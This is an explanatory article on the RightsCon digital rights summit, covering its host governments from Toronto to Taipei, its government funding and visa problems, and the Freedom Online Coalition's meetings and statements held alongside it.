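# Governments at RightsCon: host states and the Freedom Online Coalition

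## RightsCon, the Freedom Online Coalition and the ways governments take part

RightsCon is a summit on human rights in the digital age. Access Now, an international non-profit organisation, has run it since 2011, in various cities and, during the pandemic, online. Activists, lawyers, technologists, journalists, company staff and public officials attend to discuss subjects including internet shutdowns, surveillance, data protection, online hate and artificial intelligence. Governments send speakers, help fund the summit and hold their own meetings alongside it. When RightsCon meets in person, the host government also controls the border that most participants have to cross. In 2026 the host was Zambia, whose government stopped the summit a week before it was due to open.

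### How the summit works

Access Now, then called Access, held the first RightsCon on 25 and 26 October 2011 under the name Silicon Valley Human Rights Conference. About 400 people came. According to Access Now's *Outcomes Report* on the 2018 edition, the summit returned to San Francisco every second year for some years, with Rio de Janeiro, Manila and Brussels in between. It has not met in the United States since 2016.

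Attendance passed 1,000 that year and 2,500 in Toronto in 2018. It later rose above 9,000 during three online editions, and Taipei in 2025 drew more than 5,600 people from 154 countries. For Lusaka, Access Now's *RightsCon 2026 Sponsor Pack* (2025) projected more than 3,000 people in person and 2,000 online, so total attendance can be much larger than the number of people a host country has to admit.

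Participants propose most of the programme's sessions. As RightsCon describes the process, Access Now issues an open call for proposals, and applicants choose one of 18 subject categories and one of six formats: dialogue, roundtable, workshop, private meeting, lightning talk or technical demonstration. Ministries that want a session in the public programme apply the same way as other applicants. A Program Committee of outside experts reads the proposals by category and judges whether they are relevant, actionable, original, diverse and participatory. The organisers also consider region and gender across the whole programme of more than 450 sessions. They say they invite policymakers to serve on the committee, along with academics, activists and business people, but none of the 24 members listed for 2026 had a government affiliation.

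### The Freedom Online Coalition

The Freedom Online Coalition (FOC) is a group of governments that coordinate their diplomacy on human rights online. It began about six weeks after the first RightsCon, at a conference in The Hague on 8 and 9 December 2011. The Dutch foreign minister, Uri Rosenthal, launched it, and Hillary Clinton, then US Secretary of State, gave keynote remarks. It had 15 members that year, by its own count.

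The Freedom Online Coalition now has 41 members, according to its *FOC Fact Sheet* (2026), which dates from April. The United States, which chaired the group in 2023, is no longer a member. The Freedom Online Coalition (2026) announced that the US had given notice of its withdrawal in a letter of 10 February, following a White House memorandum the month before. Of the governments that have hosted RightsCon in person since 2018, Canada, Tunisia and Costa Rica are members. Taiwan is an observer, which means it can attend meetings but cannot vote, block a decision or take the chair. Zambia is neither a member nor an observer.

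The Freedom Online Coalition (2023) set out its current rules in its terms of reference. One member holds the chair for a one-year term, renewable once; Estonia held it in 2025 and Switzerland in 2026. The chair draws up the year's programme of action, organises the meetings and decides whether to start work on a statement, with advice from a steering committee of other members. Members take most decisions by a "silence procedure", under which a proposal passes unless a member objects in writing, normally within fifteen days.

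Outsiders can formally advise the Freedom Online Coalition (FOC) through its Advisory Network. The coalition's *FOC Advisory Network (FOC-AN) Terms of Reference* (2026) allows up to 30 unpaid participants from civil society, companies, universities and technical organisations, who serve two-year terms and advise independently of the member states. They can propose subjects for statements and comment on drafts. Governments must acknowledge their advice within two working days and later report what became of it, but they need not follow it. The FOC calls this arrangement "multistakeholder", the usual word in internet policy for a forum where governments, companies, civil society and technical experts all take part, though in the FOC only the governments make decisions.

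The Freedom Online Coalition's statements differ in how many governments they commit. A joint statement is issued in the name of the whole coalition, and a single objection is normally enough to block it. The drafters can then invite members to opt in, and the statement represents only the governments it lists. A chair's statement comes from the state that holds the chair. The terms of reference don't define this type of statement or set a procedure for it, so unless the text says otherwise, it commits only that state and not all 41 members. A chair's statement can also appear much faster than a joint statement, which takes about seven weeks if it uses the full time allowed for drafting, the steering committee's comments and the silence procedure.

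None of these texts creates a legal duty. In the founding declaration of the Freedom Online Coalition (FOC), the participating states "dedicate" themselves to sharing information about violations, supporting people in repressive environments and working together in international organisations. For several of the details, they say only that they "intend" to act. The declaration has no ratification clause or means of enforcement. Members have binding obligations under human rights treaties, but these apply whether or not a state belongs to the FOC. Later texts are similar. The coalition's *FOC Documents* page describes its 2023 principles on government use of surveillance technology as voluntary. The heaviest sanction in the rules is expulsion after a review, and a member can leave by writing a letter.

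### Guests, convenors and hosts

A government can take part in RightsCon as a guest, a convenor of its own meetings, the host, or a funder. It can hold several of these roles at once, and each gives it influence over different things.

Governments have taken part as guests since the first summit in 2011, when Michael Posner, then US Assistant Secretary of State for human rights, gave a keynote. Other speakers that year included the Egyptian blogger Alaa Abd El-Fattah and Google's director of public policy. A guest government controls what its officials say and reaches an audience it would struggle to assemble at home. In Toronto, Canada's foreign ministry used a session to work on a Canadian position on artificial intelligence and human rights. At the 2022 online summit, Samantha Power, head of the US aid agency USAID, helped launch a project for a technologists' code of ethics.

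Few RightsCon participants come from government. Of the 2,520 participants in Toronto, Access Now counted 6.7%, or roughly 170 people, from governments and intergovernmental organisations. Civil society made up 50.8%, or nearly 1,300 people, and companies 18%. These figures probably understate officials' influence, since a minister on the main stage reaches more people than an activist in a workshop. Still, government delegates were heavily outnumbered in most rooms, which is rare in diplomacy.

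A convenor sets its own agenda and guest list. The Freedom Online Coalition (FOC) has rules that allow its working sessions, the Strategy and Coordination Meetings, to take place alongside other events, and it gathered members, its observer and Advisory Network participants in Taipei during RightsCon 2025. Meeting there is attractive partly for practical reasons, because Advisory Network members are volunteers who get travel money only when funds allow, and many digital rights specialists attend RightsCon anyway. The governments decide what to discuss at such a meeting and what to publish afterwards, and Access Now's Program Committee has no say in either. Holding the meeting does not give governments any influence over the summit's public sessions.

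The host government has the most power because it can decide whether the summit happens. It controls visas and the border, and polices the streets around the venue. It can also publicly endorse the event, as Tunisia did when Habib Debbabi, its secretary of state for the digital economy, went to Toronto to announce that the next edition would meet in Tunis. That endorsement may encourage other ministries to cooperate and reassure nervous participants, but it also associates the event with a government whose record participants may want to criticise.

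Access Now controls registration for RightsCon, but not the visas that some participants need to attend. Its *RightsCon Participation and Privacy* policy lets anyone register, though the organisers may withdraw a badge from a person who threatens others, breaks the code of conduct or acts against the summit's values. The organisers review such cases in eight steps and make the final decision themselves.

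The same policy gives some governments indirect influence over who can attend. Since it was updated on 27 April 2026, everyone who registers has to declare that neither they nor their employer is under sanctions imposed by the United Nations, the European Union or its member states, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada or Costa Rica. Any of these authorities can therefore put a person's registration at risk by sanctioning them or their employer, even if it has no contact with RightsCon.

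### What governments pay, and the rules on their money

Access Now's *Funding* page lists the funder, month and amount of each grant the organization received from 2011 to February 2026, and labels those that went to RightsCon. The table below totals the RightsCon grants from national and provincial governments for each edition. The editions in Rio de Janeiro in 2012, San Francisco in 2014 and Manila in 2015 had no such grants.

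| Edition | For RightsCon alone | For RightsCon and other work together |
|---|---|---|
| 2011, Silicon Valley | Sweden $34,970 | |
| 2016, Silicon Valley | Netherlands $49,982 | |
| 2017, Brussels | Netherlands $50,000 | |
| 2018, Toronto | Netherlands $50,000; Ontario $19,405 | Canada $273,876 |
| 2019, Tunis | Netherlands $100,000 | Germany $55,975 |
| 2020, online | Netherlands $50,000 | |
| 2021, online | Netherlands $100,000 | |
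| 2022, online | Netherlands $118,750 | |
| 2023, San José | Switzerland $199,975; Netherlands $107,059; Canada $36,145 | United Kingdom $437,033 |
| 2025, Taipei | Netherlands $149,191; Switzerland $117,123; Taiwan $48,647; United Kingdom $25,950 | |

Two Canadian grants from late 2020, together worth $289,047, also mention RightsCon but no particular edition. Canada's International Development Research Centre, a state-owned corporation, sponsored five of the summits, giving each between $27,000 and $43,000. By February, the 2026 sponsor page listed no governments, only foundations, companies and a few other organisations.

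The Netherlands, which launched the FOC, has helped fund every edition since 2016. Every national government in the table belongs to the coalition except Taiwan, which is an observer. Governments contributed about $341,000 in sponsorship to the Taipei edition, slightly more than the $330,000 Access Now took in ticket sales. The page lists income but not costs, so we can't tell from it what share of the summit governments pay for.

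Governments give much larger sums to Access Now's work during the rest of the year. Sida, Sweden's development agency, gave $3.18 million in 2025, more than nine times what all governments together paid to sponsor the Taipei summit, although Access Now passes part of Sida's money on to other groups. Denmark, Canada, Germany, Finland and the Netherlands also regularly fund its programmes. From 2010 to 2021, development agencies supplied 52.89% of Access Now's support, foundations 26.96% and companies 16.65%, according to its *Our Funding, Transparency, and a Pathway to Sustainability*.

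Sida has since helped pay for the summit's replacement as well. In July 2026 RightsCon (2026) announced a series of activities for the rest of the year, beginning with a 24-hour online summit planned for 22 September. It thanked Sida and the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, for supporting the activities directly, but gave no amounts. The grant table lists Sida only as a funder of programmes, never as a sponsor of RightsCon, so this looks like a new kind of support from a long-standing donor.

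Access Now's *RightsCon Funding Policy* states that funding does not influence the programme, the speakers or the issues. Sponsors are not guaranteed a speaking role or a session, and the organisers turn down money that would endanger participants or the independence of the programme. US officials have spoken at the summit, but Access Now says it accepts no US government funding for any of its work, because of the possible risk to the people it supports. It also says that it does not run donor-led programmes.

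Access Now's 2026 sponsorship pack offers free tickets, a booth, introductions to other participants and visibility at high-level sessions. Larger sponsors also get private rooms for bilateral meetings and roundtables, so a foreign ministry that pays enough can both fund RightsCon and convene meetings there. The policy allows this access to people, which does not affect the choice of public sessions.

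Whether the rules are enough depends on how one thinks influence works. An outsider could roughly check the ban on selling speaking slots by comparing the list of sponsors with the programme. The broader promise that money has no influence is harder to test. In OpenGlobalRights' *How do funders shape the digital rights agenda?*, the organisers of a workshop at RightsCon argued that if one party to a multistakeholder process can sway another by controlling its funding, the legitimacy of the outcome comes into question. This can happen without any instruction from the donor, because an organisation that gets half its income from development agencies may hesitate to embarrass one of them.

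There is little evidence that governments have used their funding to steer RightsCon. Global Affairs Canada's *Grants and Contributions* record for one payment to Access Now lists the results the ministry expected, including more accountable governments and data protection rules that respect rights. Access Now campaigns for those things anyway, so the record is weak evidence of steering, though it does show that the money was given for a purpose. Having multiple donors also offers some protection, since no single government could end the summit by withdrawing its sponsorship.

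The more immediate effect of government money may be on who can afford to attend. Access Now uses sponsorship to pay for the venue, staff and free tickets, and for the flights, accommodation and visas of grassroots activists from the Global South. If sponsors left, these activists would probably be affected first. The funding policy does not affect a host government's decisions about visas or its border, and a host can exert that power without contributing money.

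## Host governments from Toronto to Taipei, 2018 to 2025

Access Now made visa arrangements with the host government for three of the four in-person summits between 2018 and 2025. The arrangement for San José in 2023 failed just before the opening, which kept more than 300 people out. Access Now has since given visas much more weight when choosing where to meet.

### Toronto, 2018

Based on its usual rotation, RightsCon was due back in San Francisco in 2018. Access Now moved it to Toronto and praised Canada for standing against "global trends towards isolationism and exclusion", but did not name any country that followed them. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press freedom group with two sessions on the programme, attributed the move to the US travel ban, which affected journalists and activists from several countries (*RightsCon Toronto*, 2018).

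Canada's immigration department became a partner in the visa process, though Access Now didn't explain what officials did for applicants. The organisers themselves wrote invitation letters, found a pro bono immigration lawyer and held information sessions, the second of them seven weeks before the opening. *Getting to RightsCon Toronto* (Access Now, 2018) warned that a Canadian visa could take months, so the second session was late for anyone who had not yet applied. Access Now later listed visa refusals and limited funding among the reasons some people were missing from Toronto, but gave no numbers for either.

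Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) helped fund the summit. Its record of the grant, *Support for the Rightscon Toronto 2018 conference* (2018), mentions 1,200 participants from Cameroon, Pakistan, Venezuela and other countries of the Global South who received free tickets. That number is a poor guide to who attended, since only about 27% of the 2,520 registered participants, or some 675 people, came from outside North America and Europe. Some ticket holders may have lived in Canada or the United States, and others may have dropped out before the final count.

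Besides its session on a Canadian position on artificial intelligence and human rights, Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, held a discussion at the conference on how to counter disinformation while protecting free expression. Its Digital Inclusion Lab launched a gender equality playbook that recommended practices on access to technology, sexist traditions, education and international rules. Access Now listed Mélanie Joly, then Minister of Canadian Heritage, among the speakers.

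The best-known text from that summit, the Toronto Declaration, came from Amnesty International and Access Now rather than the Canadian government. The two groups led the drafting, with help from a committee of activists and academics, and finished it at a full-day event before the summit opened. The declaration sets out what states must do and what companies should do to prevent discrimination by machine learning systems (programs that learn patterns from data). It also calls for effective remedies for people who suffer such discrimination. Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation had endorsed the text by its launch.

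### Tunis, 2019

Access Now had run an office in Tunis since 2013, and RightsCon had not yet taken place in Africa or the Middle East. Access Now described Tunisia as a "new democracy" and a beacon of hope for the region. The Tunisian government associated itself early with the choice of Tunis as host, when its secretary of state announced it in Toronto.

There is much less evidence of what the government did after that. Khaled Ben-Younes, from the ministry for communication technologies and the digital economy, was one of 14 "regional champions" who advised the organisers on the programme and the local context. Most of the others came from civil society. Access Now's *RightsCon Tunis Opening Ceremonies* (2019) lists speakers including the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner and the Kenyan writer Nanjala Nyabola, but no Tunisian official. Tunisia also doesn't appear among the governments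 that gave grants for the summit.

The most concrete commitment by a Tunisian public body came from the central bank. Tunisia did not allow residents or companies to make international payment transfers, which was a problem for start-ups and civil society groups. In a closed session on the subject, the bank agreed to start negotiations on an international payment system and to coordinate with other central banks in the Maghreb. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private investment, offered technical support, and the payments company Stripe announced a preliminary agreement to operate a tool for start-ups. Access Now published these promises four months later without reporting any progress on them. Even so, the session brought the central bank together with people who wanted it to change a national rule, which would have been harder to arrange in Toronto.

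On the last day of the summit, Tunisian activists and colleagues from the region also briefed ambassadors and embassy staff, including those of Canada, Sweden and the United States, on election integrity, privacy and misinformation. Many of the diplomats promised to do more for digital rights in the region.

Access Now's account of Tunis mentions no large-scale visa failure, and 36% of the 2,797 participants came from Africa. The organisers were more worried about safety. After consulting members of at-risk communities, they set up what they called a secure summit zone for the first time. They also published security guides and adapted the programme for sensitive conversations. They worked with unnamed "local and international partners", so it isn't clear how far the Tunisian authorities were involved.

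### San José, 2023

At the close of the Tunis summit, Access Now announced Costa Rica as the next host. RightsCon had never met in Central America, and Access Now pointed to Costa Rica's feminist and LGBTQ movements and to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which is based there. The science and technology minister, Luis Adrián Salazar, said in The Tico Times' *Costa Rica will host RightsCon 2020* (2019) that the choice was no coincidence, and cited a national digital strategy centred on people and human rights. The pandemic forced the 2020 summit and the next two online, and San José hosted RightsCon in June 2023. It drew 8,332 participants, 2,871 of them in person.

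People of many nationalities need a visa for Costa Rica, and the required documents can be hard to assemble. Four months before the summit, Access Now offered participants a free, optional service to simplify the process. *Launching the RightsCon Costa Rica participant support initiatives* described Access Now's partnerships with the country's Migration Office and other bodies to reduce the requirements. Applicants would send a form and documents by 7 April, learn the decision by 28 April and, if approved, collect a visa at the airport.

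The route closed two days before the summit opened, according to *Rights Con Costa Rica 2023*, a participant's account (McClearn, 2023). Access Now said it closed in "the final days", by which time it was too late for most people to try the ordinary procedure. Costa Rica had also unexpectedly ended visa-free entry for one country shortly before the summit, according to Access Now's *An open letter to the RightsCon community about RightsCon Costa Rica*, which did not name the country. More than 300 people who had applied through the scheme received no visa, roughly one for every ten who attended in person. Almost all were from the Global Majority, the organisers' term for the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions outside the rich West. Africans were the worst affected, followed by people from the Asia-Pacific region.

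Some of those who did travel had trouble at the border. Nyabola, by then a member of Access Now's board, said that Costa Rican agents had picked out many Black and brown participants and detained them for up to three hours, and that some were later deported. Context, a news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, reported her account. Access Now also received reports of racial profiling, arbitrary detention and harassment, though some of these concerned transit points in other countries. It published no count of such cases, so their scale is much less certain than the scale of the visa refusals.

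Costa Rica's government denied responsibility. Its foreign minister, Arnoldo André Tinoco, said in a video statement that the 300 people had "failed to comply with the minimum requirements to enter the country". This doesn't settle much, because the arrangement, as Access Now had described it, was meant to reduce those requirements. The minister's statement, as Context quoted it, did not mention any such agreement. It is also unclear how far the applications had got. McClearn wrote that the participants had already been granted visas on arrival, while Access Now said in its letter only that they had applied. If the Migration Office had approved the applications in April, the government broke a promise to each of these people. Otherwise, they were travelling in reliance on a negotiation, and the organisers should have warned them sooner.

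Access Now accepted part of the blame. It published its first response during the summit, in a note to its *Joint Statement* on passports and visas, which many other organisations also signed. In the note, Access Now accused the Costa Rican government of breaking its commitments, but acknowledged that the special route had left people with few alternatives when it failed. It concluded that organisers "cannot depend on government decision makers and bureaucracies" to serve their community's needs.

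Access Now apologized in its open letter in August. It wrote that it had been badly prepared, despite having lawyers, security experts and a local travel company on hand, and that it had relied on affected participants to guide its response while they were still dealing with their own experiences. It thanked the activists who were holding it to account, most of them Black and brown women. It promised more openness about where and when RightsCon meets, a new approach to visa support and travel funding, and a review of the summit's size and timetable.

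Access Now then held 19 consultation calls with participants, for which more than 700 people registered (Access Now, 2023). Five of the calls dealt with barriers to travel, region by region. The exclusion from San José came up in almost every call, whatever its subject. Access Now reported that people described the financial and emotional strain on those shut out.

Online participation was not an adequate substitute for many of them. Obioma Adesewa Okonkwo, a Nigerian lawyer booked to speak, had applied for a visa several months ahead and arranged to take part online when no answer came. She told Context that she had been shut out of discussions with advocates from other continents. Kathryn Nwajiaku-Dahou, of the think tank ODI, said that powerful relationships form in the corridors of such meetings. Her argument applies especially to RightsCon, where coalitions often begin when people meet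 between sessions.

The same complaint was already common at other conferences. Devex's *How visa laws hamper development work and what to do about it* cited figures showing that 9% of European and North American academics had visa difficulties, compared with 33% of those from Africa and 40% from Asia. Grassroots activists may well fare worse, since academics usually have an employer to vouch for them. Perrone's *The call to end 'abject humiliation' over development conferences* (2023) reported that almost 1,400 people from the Global South signed an open letter to funders that November about the "abject humiliation" of applying for visas to attend development conferences. Amnesty International's *Europe* (2025) found a strong correlation between a country's citizens needing visas for Europe's Schengen area and its population being racialised as Black, Asian or Muslim, although the rules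 do not mention race.

Okonkwo wanted organisers to choose countries with open visa policies. The joint statement put more of the burden on governments, and called for any state where digital rights groups planned to meet to commit formally to a clear process for admitting every participant. Such a commitment would help but may not be enough. The United States has obligations as a host of the United Nations, yet the Ugandan climate activist Hamira Kobusingye said she was denied a visa for the UN's 2023 water conference in New York. The State Department replied that consular officers decide each case under US law. A non-profit organisation has far less leverage than the UN, so its choice of country is probably the strongest protection it can offer, though San José showed that moving a summit out of the rich West does not by itself solve the problem.

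### Taipei, 2025

Access Now usually names the next host at the closing ceremony. In San José it delayed the announcement and reviewed research it had begun in 2019 for a summit in Asia. Access Now's *We're headed to South Korea* set out the new criteria later that year. They included visa rules and how people experienced them in practice, the presence of embassies, the government's receptiveness, civic freedoms, elections and geopolitical tension. Access Now still chose South Korea, its first choice since 2020, partly because the South Korean government seemed supportive. It also promised to hold the 2026 summit in Africa.

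In May 2024 Access Now moved the 2025 summit from South Korea to Taiwan. *Sharing an update on the location and dates for RightsCon 2025* did not criticise South Korea, and explained the decision to leave only by saying that "the context in which we were planning evolved". The main practical reason it gave for choosing Taiwan was that the country already had an electronic visa process for people attending international conferences. Costa Rica's process had depended on a special arrangement. An established procedure is safer because officials know how to run it and applicants can find out earlier whether it has worked.

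The choice of Taipei also gave the summit a political meaning it had not had under earlier hosts. China claims Taiwan as its territory, most states do not recognise its government, and it has no seat at the UN. The summit gave Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs a way to bring together foreign officials, companies and activists despite these limits. The ministry signed an agreement with Access Now on 20 August 2024 and said in its announcement, *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Welcomes RightsCon to Taiwan*, that it hoped the event would establish Taiwan as "an indispensable global partner in democracy". On the opening day, the digital minister, Huang Yen-nan, spoke of authoritarian regimes that use technology for surveillance in a "new global cold war", according to the ministry's *Taiwan Hosts Global Digital Rights Conference, Showcasing Commitment to Freedom and Democracy*.

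Access Now's executive director, Alejandro Mayoral Baños, called the choice of Taiwan "a natural step" in Focus Taiwan's *RightsCon digital rights summit to be held in Taipei for first time*, and praised the country's commitment to democracy and human rights. But a few months earlier, Access Now had ruled out other countries in the region partly because of geopolitical tension. It evidently thought Taiwan's easier visas and free civil society were worth the risk.

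Accounts of the government's role differ. The ministry called the August agreement a letter of intent and described Access Now as "the conference organizer". Taiwan Today's *Taiwan to host RightsCon in 2025* (2024), from an outlet that Taiwan's foreign ministry publishes, called the agreement a memorandum of understanding to "jointly organize" the summit. The Taipei Times (2025) used similar words, and Sunuwar (2025), writing for the Indigenous rights group Cultural Survival, said the summit was "hosted jointly" by Access Now and the ministry. Access Now wrote of "close cooperation" with the ministry and named a Taiwanese non-profit, the Open Culture Foundation, as its local partner. Neither side's accounts used "co-host" as the official term, and "government partner" fits the evidence better.

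The partnership did produce visas, and Access Now helped 362 people apply through the electronic process, about one in nine of the 3,249 who attended in person. It also issued 746 invitation letters and spent $216,656 supporting 126 people, up from $126,083 for 86 in San José (Access Now, 2025). The Global Majority's share of all participants rose from 52% to 60%, but the number of African participants, including those online, fell from 1,036 to 522. Much of that fall probably reflects a 55% drop in online attendance overall, though easier visas also do not reduce the cost of flying to Taipei from cities such as Lagos.

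Taiwan's leaders were far more visible than Tunisia's had been. Vice President Hsiao Bi-khim and Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun opened the summit, and the foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, addressed 130 guests at Access Now's dinner. According to taiwanngo.tw (2025), Mayoral Baños thanked the government at the dinner for its "generous support". The digital ministry said no host government had given an opening address before. The ministry took part in 11 official sessions, held nine side events and was invited to four closed meetings on artificial intelligence and cybersecurity.

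*RightsCon 2025 Successfully Concludes in Taipei* (2025), from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, put the event's economic value at more than NT$100 million (about $3.1 million) without explaining the figure. It also claimed that the event had helped Taiwan overcome long-standing barriers to global discussions on AI. This second claim has some support. Taiwanese officials joined follow-up talks to that month's AI summit in Paris, and Taiwan and 11 other governments, including France, Germany, the United Kingdom and Ghana, took part in a meeting of cyber ambassadors and digital diplomats. None of the 11 has formal diplomatic relations with Taipei. Taiwan rarely gets this much diplomatic access in one week, although the access did not amount to recognition.

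Participants criticised their host despite the official welcome. Amnesty International's Taiwanese section and its partners prepared a statement for President Lai Ching-te on the second day. It had seven signatories and concerned human rights problems in the digitisation of government data and other parts of Taiwan's internet policy. Amnesty International's *Taiwan* (2025) announced it in advance, and Access Now included it among the summit's highlights. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance that works on free expression and privacy in the technology industry, held a workshop with the digital ministry on online harms and content regulation, according to its *Looking Back at RightsCon 2025* (2025). A host that wants to display its democratic record has good reason to tolerate such criticism, and suppressing it in front of 3,000 activists would have been embarrassing.

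The Trump administration's halt to foreign aid spending in late January, weeks before the opening, caused the worst disruption in Taipei. Many participants cancelled or switched to attending online. Access Now takes no US government money itself, but many groups in its community did, and with help from partner organisations it found emergency funds for some of them. It also faced complaints about bringing governments and companies together with activists, including about who should get a platform, and promised further consultation.

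The table uses Access Now's attendance figures and leaves out people who took part online.

| Year | City | Participants in person | Government partner | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Toronto | 2,520 | Canada's immigration department | Visa refusals, number unknown |
| 2019 | Tunis | 2,797 | Tunisia's digital economy ministry, in a limited advisory role | Safety of at-risk participants |
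| 2023 | San José | 2,871 | Costa Rica's Migration Office | Visa-on-arrival scheme failed; more than 300 people excluded |
| 2025 | Taipei | 3,249 | Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs | Cancellations after the US aid freeze |

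## The Freedom Online Coalition's meetings and statements at RightsCon, 2018 to 2025

Members of the Freedom Online Coalition (FOC) held working meetings alongside all four in-person RightsCon summits between 2018 and 2025, and ran sessions on the public programme. They mostly used the working meetings to coordinate and plan texts, and the public sessions to present what they had already agreed. Civil society had some influence over the drafts, mainly through the Advisory Network and occasional consultations.

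### The Toronto meeting of May 2018

The Freedom Online Coalition met on 15 May 2018, the day before RightsCon opened in Toronto, and published the minutes (Freedom Online Coalition, 2018). Eleven of its 30 member governments attended: Austria, Canada, Costa Rica, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ghana, the Netherlands, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The meeting began with a briefing on the Digital Defenders Partnership, an emergency fund that the FOC had launched in 2012 for bloggers, journalists and activists. The fund made 18 emergency grants in 2017, which supported nearly 3,000 people and 218 organisations, but it received more requests than it could meet.

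Participants spent much of the meeting planning. Germany, which chaired the FOC, was organising the coalition's annual conference in Berlin that November and expected more than 400 participants, including 45 to 50 governments. Finland asked for more groups from the global South and Asia. Canada had started a statement on shrinking civic space, and the UK was to lead one on cybersecurity laws. The first face-to-face meeting with the new Advisory Network was scheduled for that week, and the FOC's secretariat encouraged governments to use it.

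Members then described their concerns. Canada raised automated systems and accountability. The United States proposed joint demarches (formal diplomatic protests) over worrying situations in particular countries. The minutes list no follow-up to either point, though the secretariat agreed to look into a platform for sharing information about diplomatic activities.

### The statement on internet censorship

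The Freedom Online Coalition (FOC) issued its joint statement on state-sponsored censorship before the 2018 Toronto summit opened, although Access Now's report on the summit says that thirty governments condemned such censorship in a joint statement "at RightsCon Toronto". The minutes of 15 May already describe the statement as issued, and *FOC Issues Joint Statement on Internet Censorship* (2018) announced that members would formally introduce it at an open session the next day. The statement itself is dated only "May 2018". The FOC launched it at RightsCon, but the audience there had no chance to change the wording.

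The Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Joint Statement on Internet Censorship* (2018) defines censorship as "all state-driven content restriction, moderation or manipulation online" that violates international human rights law. This includes censorship that a state carries out through third parties or automated systems. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows restrictions on expression that have a basis in law and are necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. A government that thinks its own blocking orders pass this test can therefore support the statement and continue to block websites.

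The members called on all states not to restrict content unlawfully, and not to disrupt networks or use censorship technology in breach of their international obligations. They also wanted governments to help companies make content moderation more transparent and to encourage fair remedies in disputed cases. They asked less of companies, mainly that they be more open about moderation, automation and remedies. The statement names no offending country and sets no deadline.

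On 25 June 2018, Australia addressed the UN Human Rights Council on behalf of 24 members of the coalition's Geneva network. The speech, which Norway's government published as the Freedom Online Coalition's *Item 2 and 3* (2018), repeats several sentences of the May statement almost word for word. Germany had told the Toronto meeting that members would use the statement at the council in June, so this is a clear case of diplomats using a RightsCon text at the UN. There is no evidence on whether any government censored less as a result.

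### Tunis and the online summits

Ten governments, including Tunisia as host, attended the working meeting in Tunis, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *Minutes of the FOC's Strategy and Coordination Meeting* (2019). They spent part of the meeting discussing why joint statements were hard to write. Canada pointed out that members could agree on general language faster, but that more detailed language would have a stronger effect on policy. The Netherlands wanted members to know who had objected to a draft under the silence procedure, and why. This suggests that a government could hold up a text without telling the others its reasons.

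Advisory Network members had a better chance to influence a text in Tunis than the audience had in Toronto. Estonia and the Netherlands, by then leading the statement on cybersecurity laws, had asked the network for advice and discussed the subject with its members at the summit. The Freedom Online Coalition's *Minutes of the Friends of the Chair Call #6* (2019) set a deadline of 1 July for the network's comments, in time for the first draft. Canada had meanwhile finished the coalition's *FOC Joint Statement on Defending Civic Space Online* (2019), about a year after starting it. The coalition had planned to use that statement to test a new procedure for taking the network's advice.

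The best evidence that RightsCon participants contributed to an FOC text comes from the online summit of July 2020. The coalition's task force on artificial intelligence and human rights, led by Canada, held a workshop there with civil society before developing a joint statement. Canada launched the statement that November at the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy. The forum's *IGF 2020 Pre-Event #65 Promoting Rights-Respecting AI* (2020) credits input from civil society "beginning with consultations at RightsCon". But Canada had raised automated systems in Toronto two years earlier, and was already leading work on an AI statement by the time of the Tunis meeting. The idea for the statement therefore came before the workshop, and only the earlier drafts would show which passages the workshop changed.

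There is no evidence that the FOC met at the 2021 online summit. Its members held three virtual consultations of their own that March to review the coalition's first ten years.

### The announcements of 2022

Two foreign ministers gave the FOC more publicity at the 2022 online summit. Mélanie Joly, by then Canada's foreign minister, launched a Global Campaign on Digital Inclusion and invited everyone to answer "What does Digital Inclusion mean to you?" A panel then discussed connectivity, digital literacy, civic participation and online safety. The Freedom Online Coalition (2022) published a summary of the discussion but no commitments to spend money or pass new laws.

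Antony Blinken, the US Secretary of State, announced in a conversation with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa that the United States would chair the coalition in 2023, for the first time. The FOC lists the conversation among its RightsCon sessions. But Rose Jackson of DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said in the DFRLab transcript *Wendy Sherman on the United States' priorities* that Blinken had made the announcement at DFRLab's own conference in Brussels. Both may be right, since RightsCon was online and could have shown a conversation held elsewhere.

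Less prominent sessions that week were more practical. At one session on internet shutdowns, people who measure network disruptions asked for a quick way to share information about them, and participants suggested that embassies monitor shutdowns too.

### San José and the surveillance principles

Twenty governments, Taiwan as observer and 22 Advisory Network members took part in the meeting in San José on 5 June 2023, some online. A Costa Rican official welcomed the governments and expressed her country's support for the coalition. The minutes in the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Strategy and Coordination Meeting* (2023) don't mention the visa scheme that had just failed, although several of the governments present were paying for civil society members to attend the meeting.

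Two days later the United States led a public panel on "a positive vision for the Internet". Uzra Zeya, a US under secretary of state, opened it. The speakers included a Dutch ambassador, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and the founder of China Digital Times. According to the Freedom Online Coalition (2023), the summit also gave members a chance to publicise recent work, including their principles on government surveillance.

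The members had published the Freedom Online Coalition's *Guiding Principles on Government Use of Surveillance Technologies* (2023) in March, so RightsCon again served to promote a finished text. All 36 members at the time agreed to it, as did eight other participants in that month's Summit for Democracy, according to ICNL's *Guiding Principles on Government Use of Surveillance Technologies* (2023), a notice from the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law. The principles apply to three kinds of misuse:

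- internet controls that suppress human rights or unjustly limit access to information;
- video surveillance combined with AI to identify and monitor people persistently without a proper legal basis;
- analysis of large datasets to enforce laws in a discriminatory way or to target journalists, activists, minorities and political opponents.

Under the principles, governments should have a legal basis for surveillance, collect only relevant or necessary data, limit how long they keep it, and give people access to courts or other remedies. They should also test systems for bias, train officials and require contractors to disclose data breaches. But they are only "encouraged" to keep logs of how they use the technology, and need only consider how to notify people they may have watched. The principles apply only to the three areas, and commercial spyware, which breaks into individual phones, doesn't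 fit neatly into any of them.

The United States dealt with spyware separately. In her speech as the coalition's incoming host that March, US Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman pointed to an executive order issued a few hours earlier. It barred the US government from using commercial spyware that threatened national security or that foreign actors had misused to abuse human rights. Unlike the voluntary principles, the order was binding on US agencies. Sherman presented it as part of the US agenda for its year as chair, but did not say that the coalition had brought it about.

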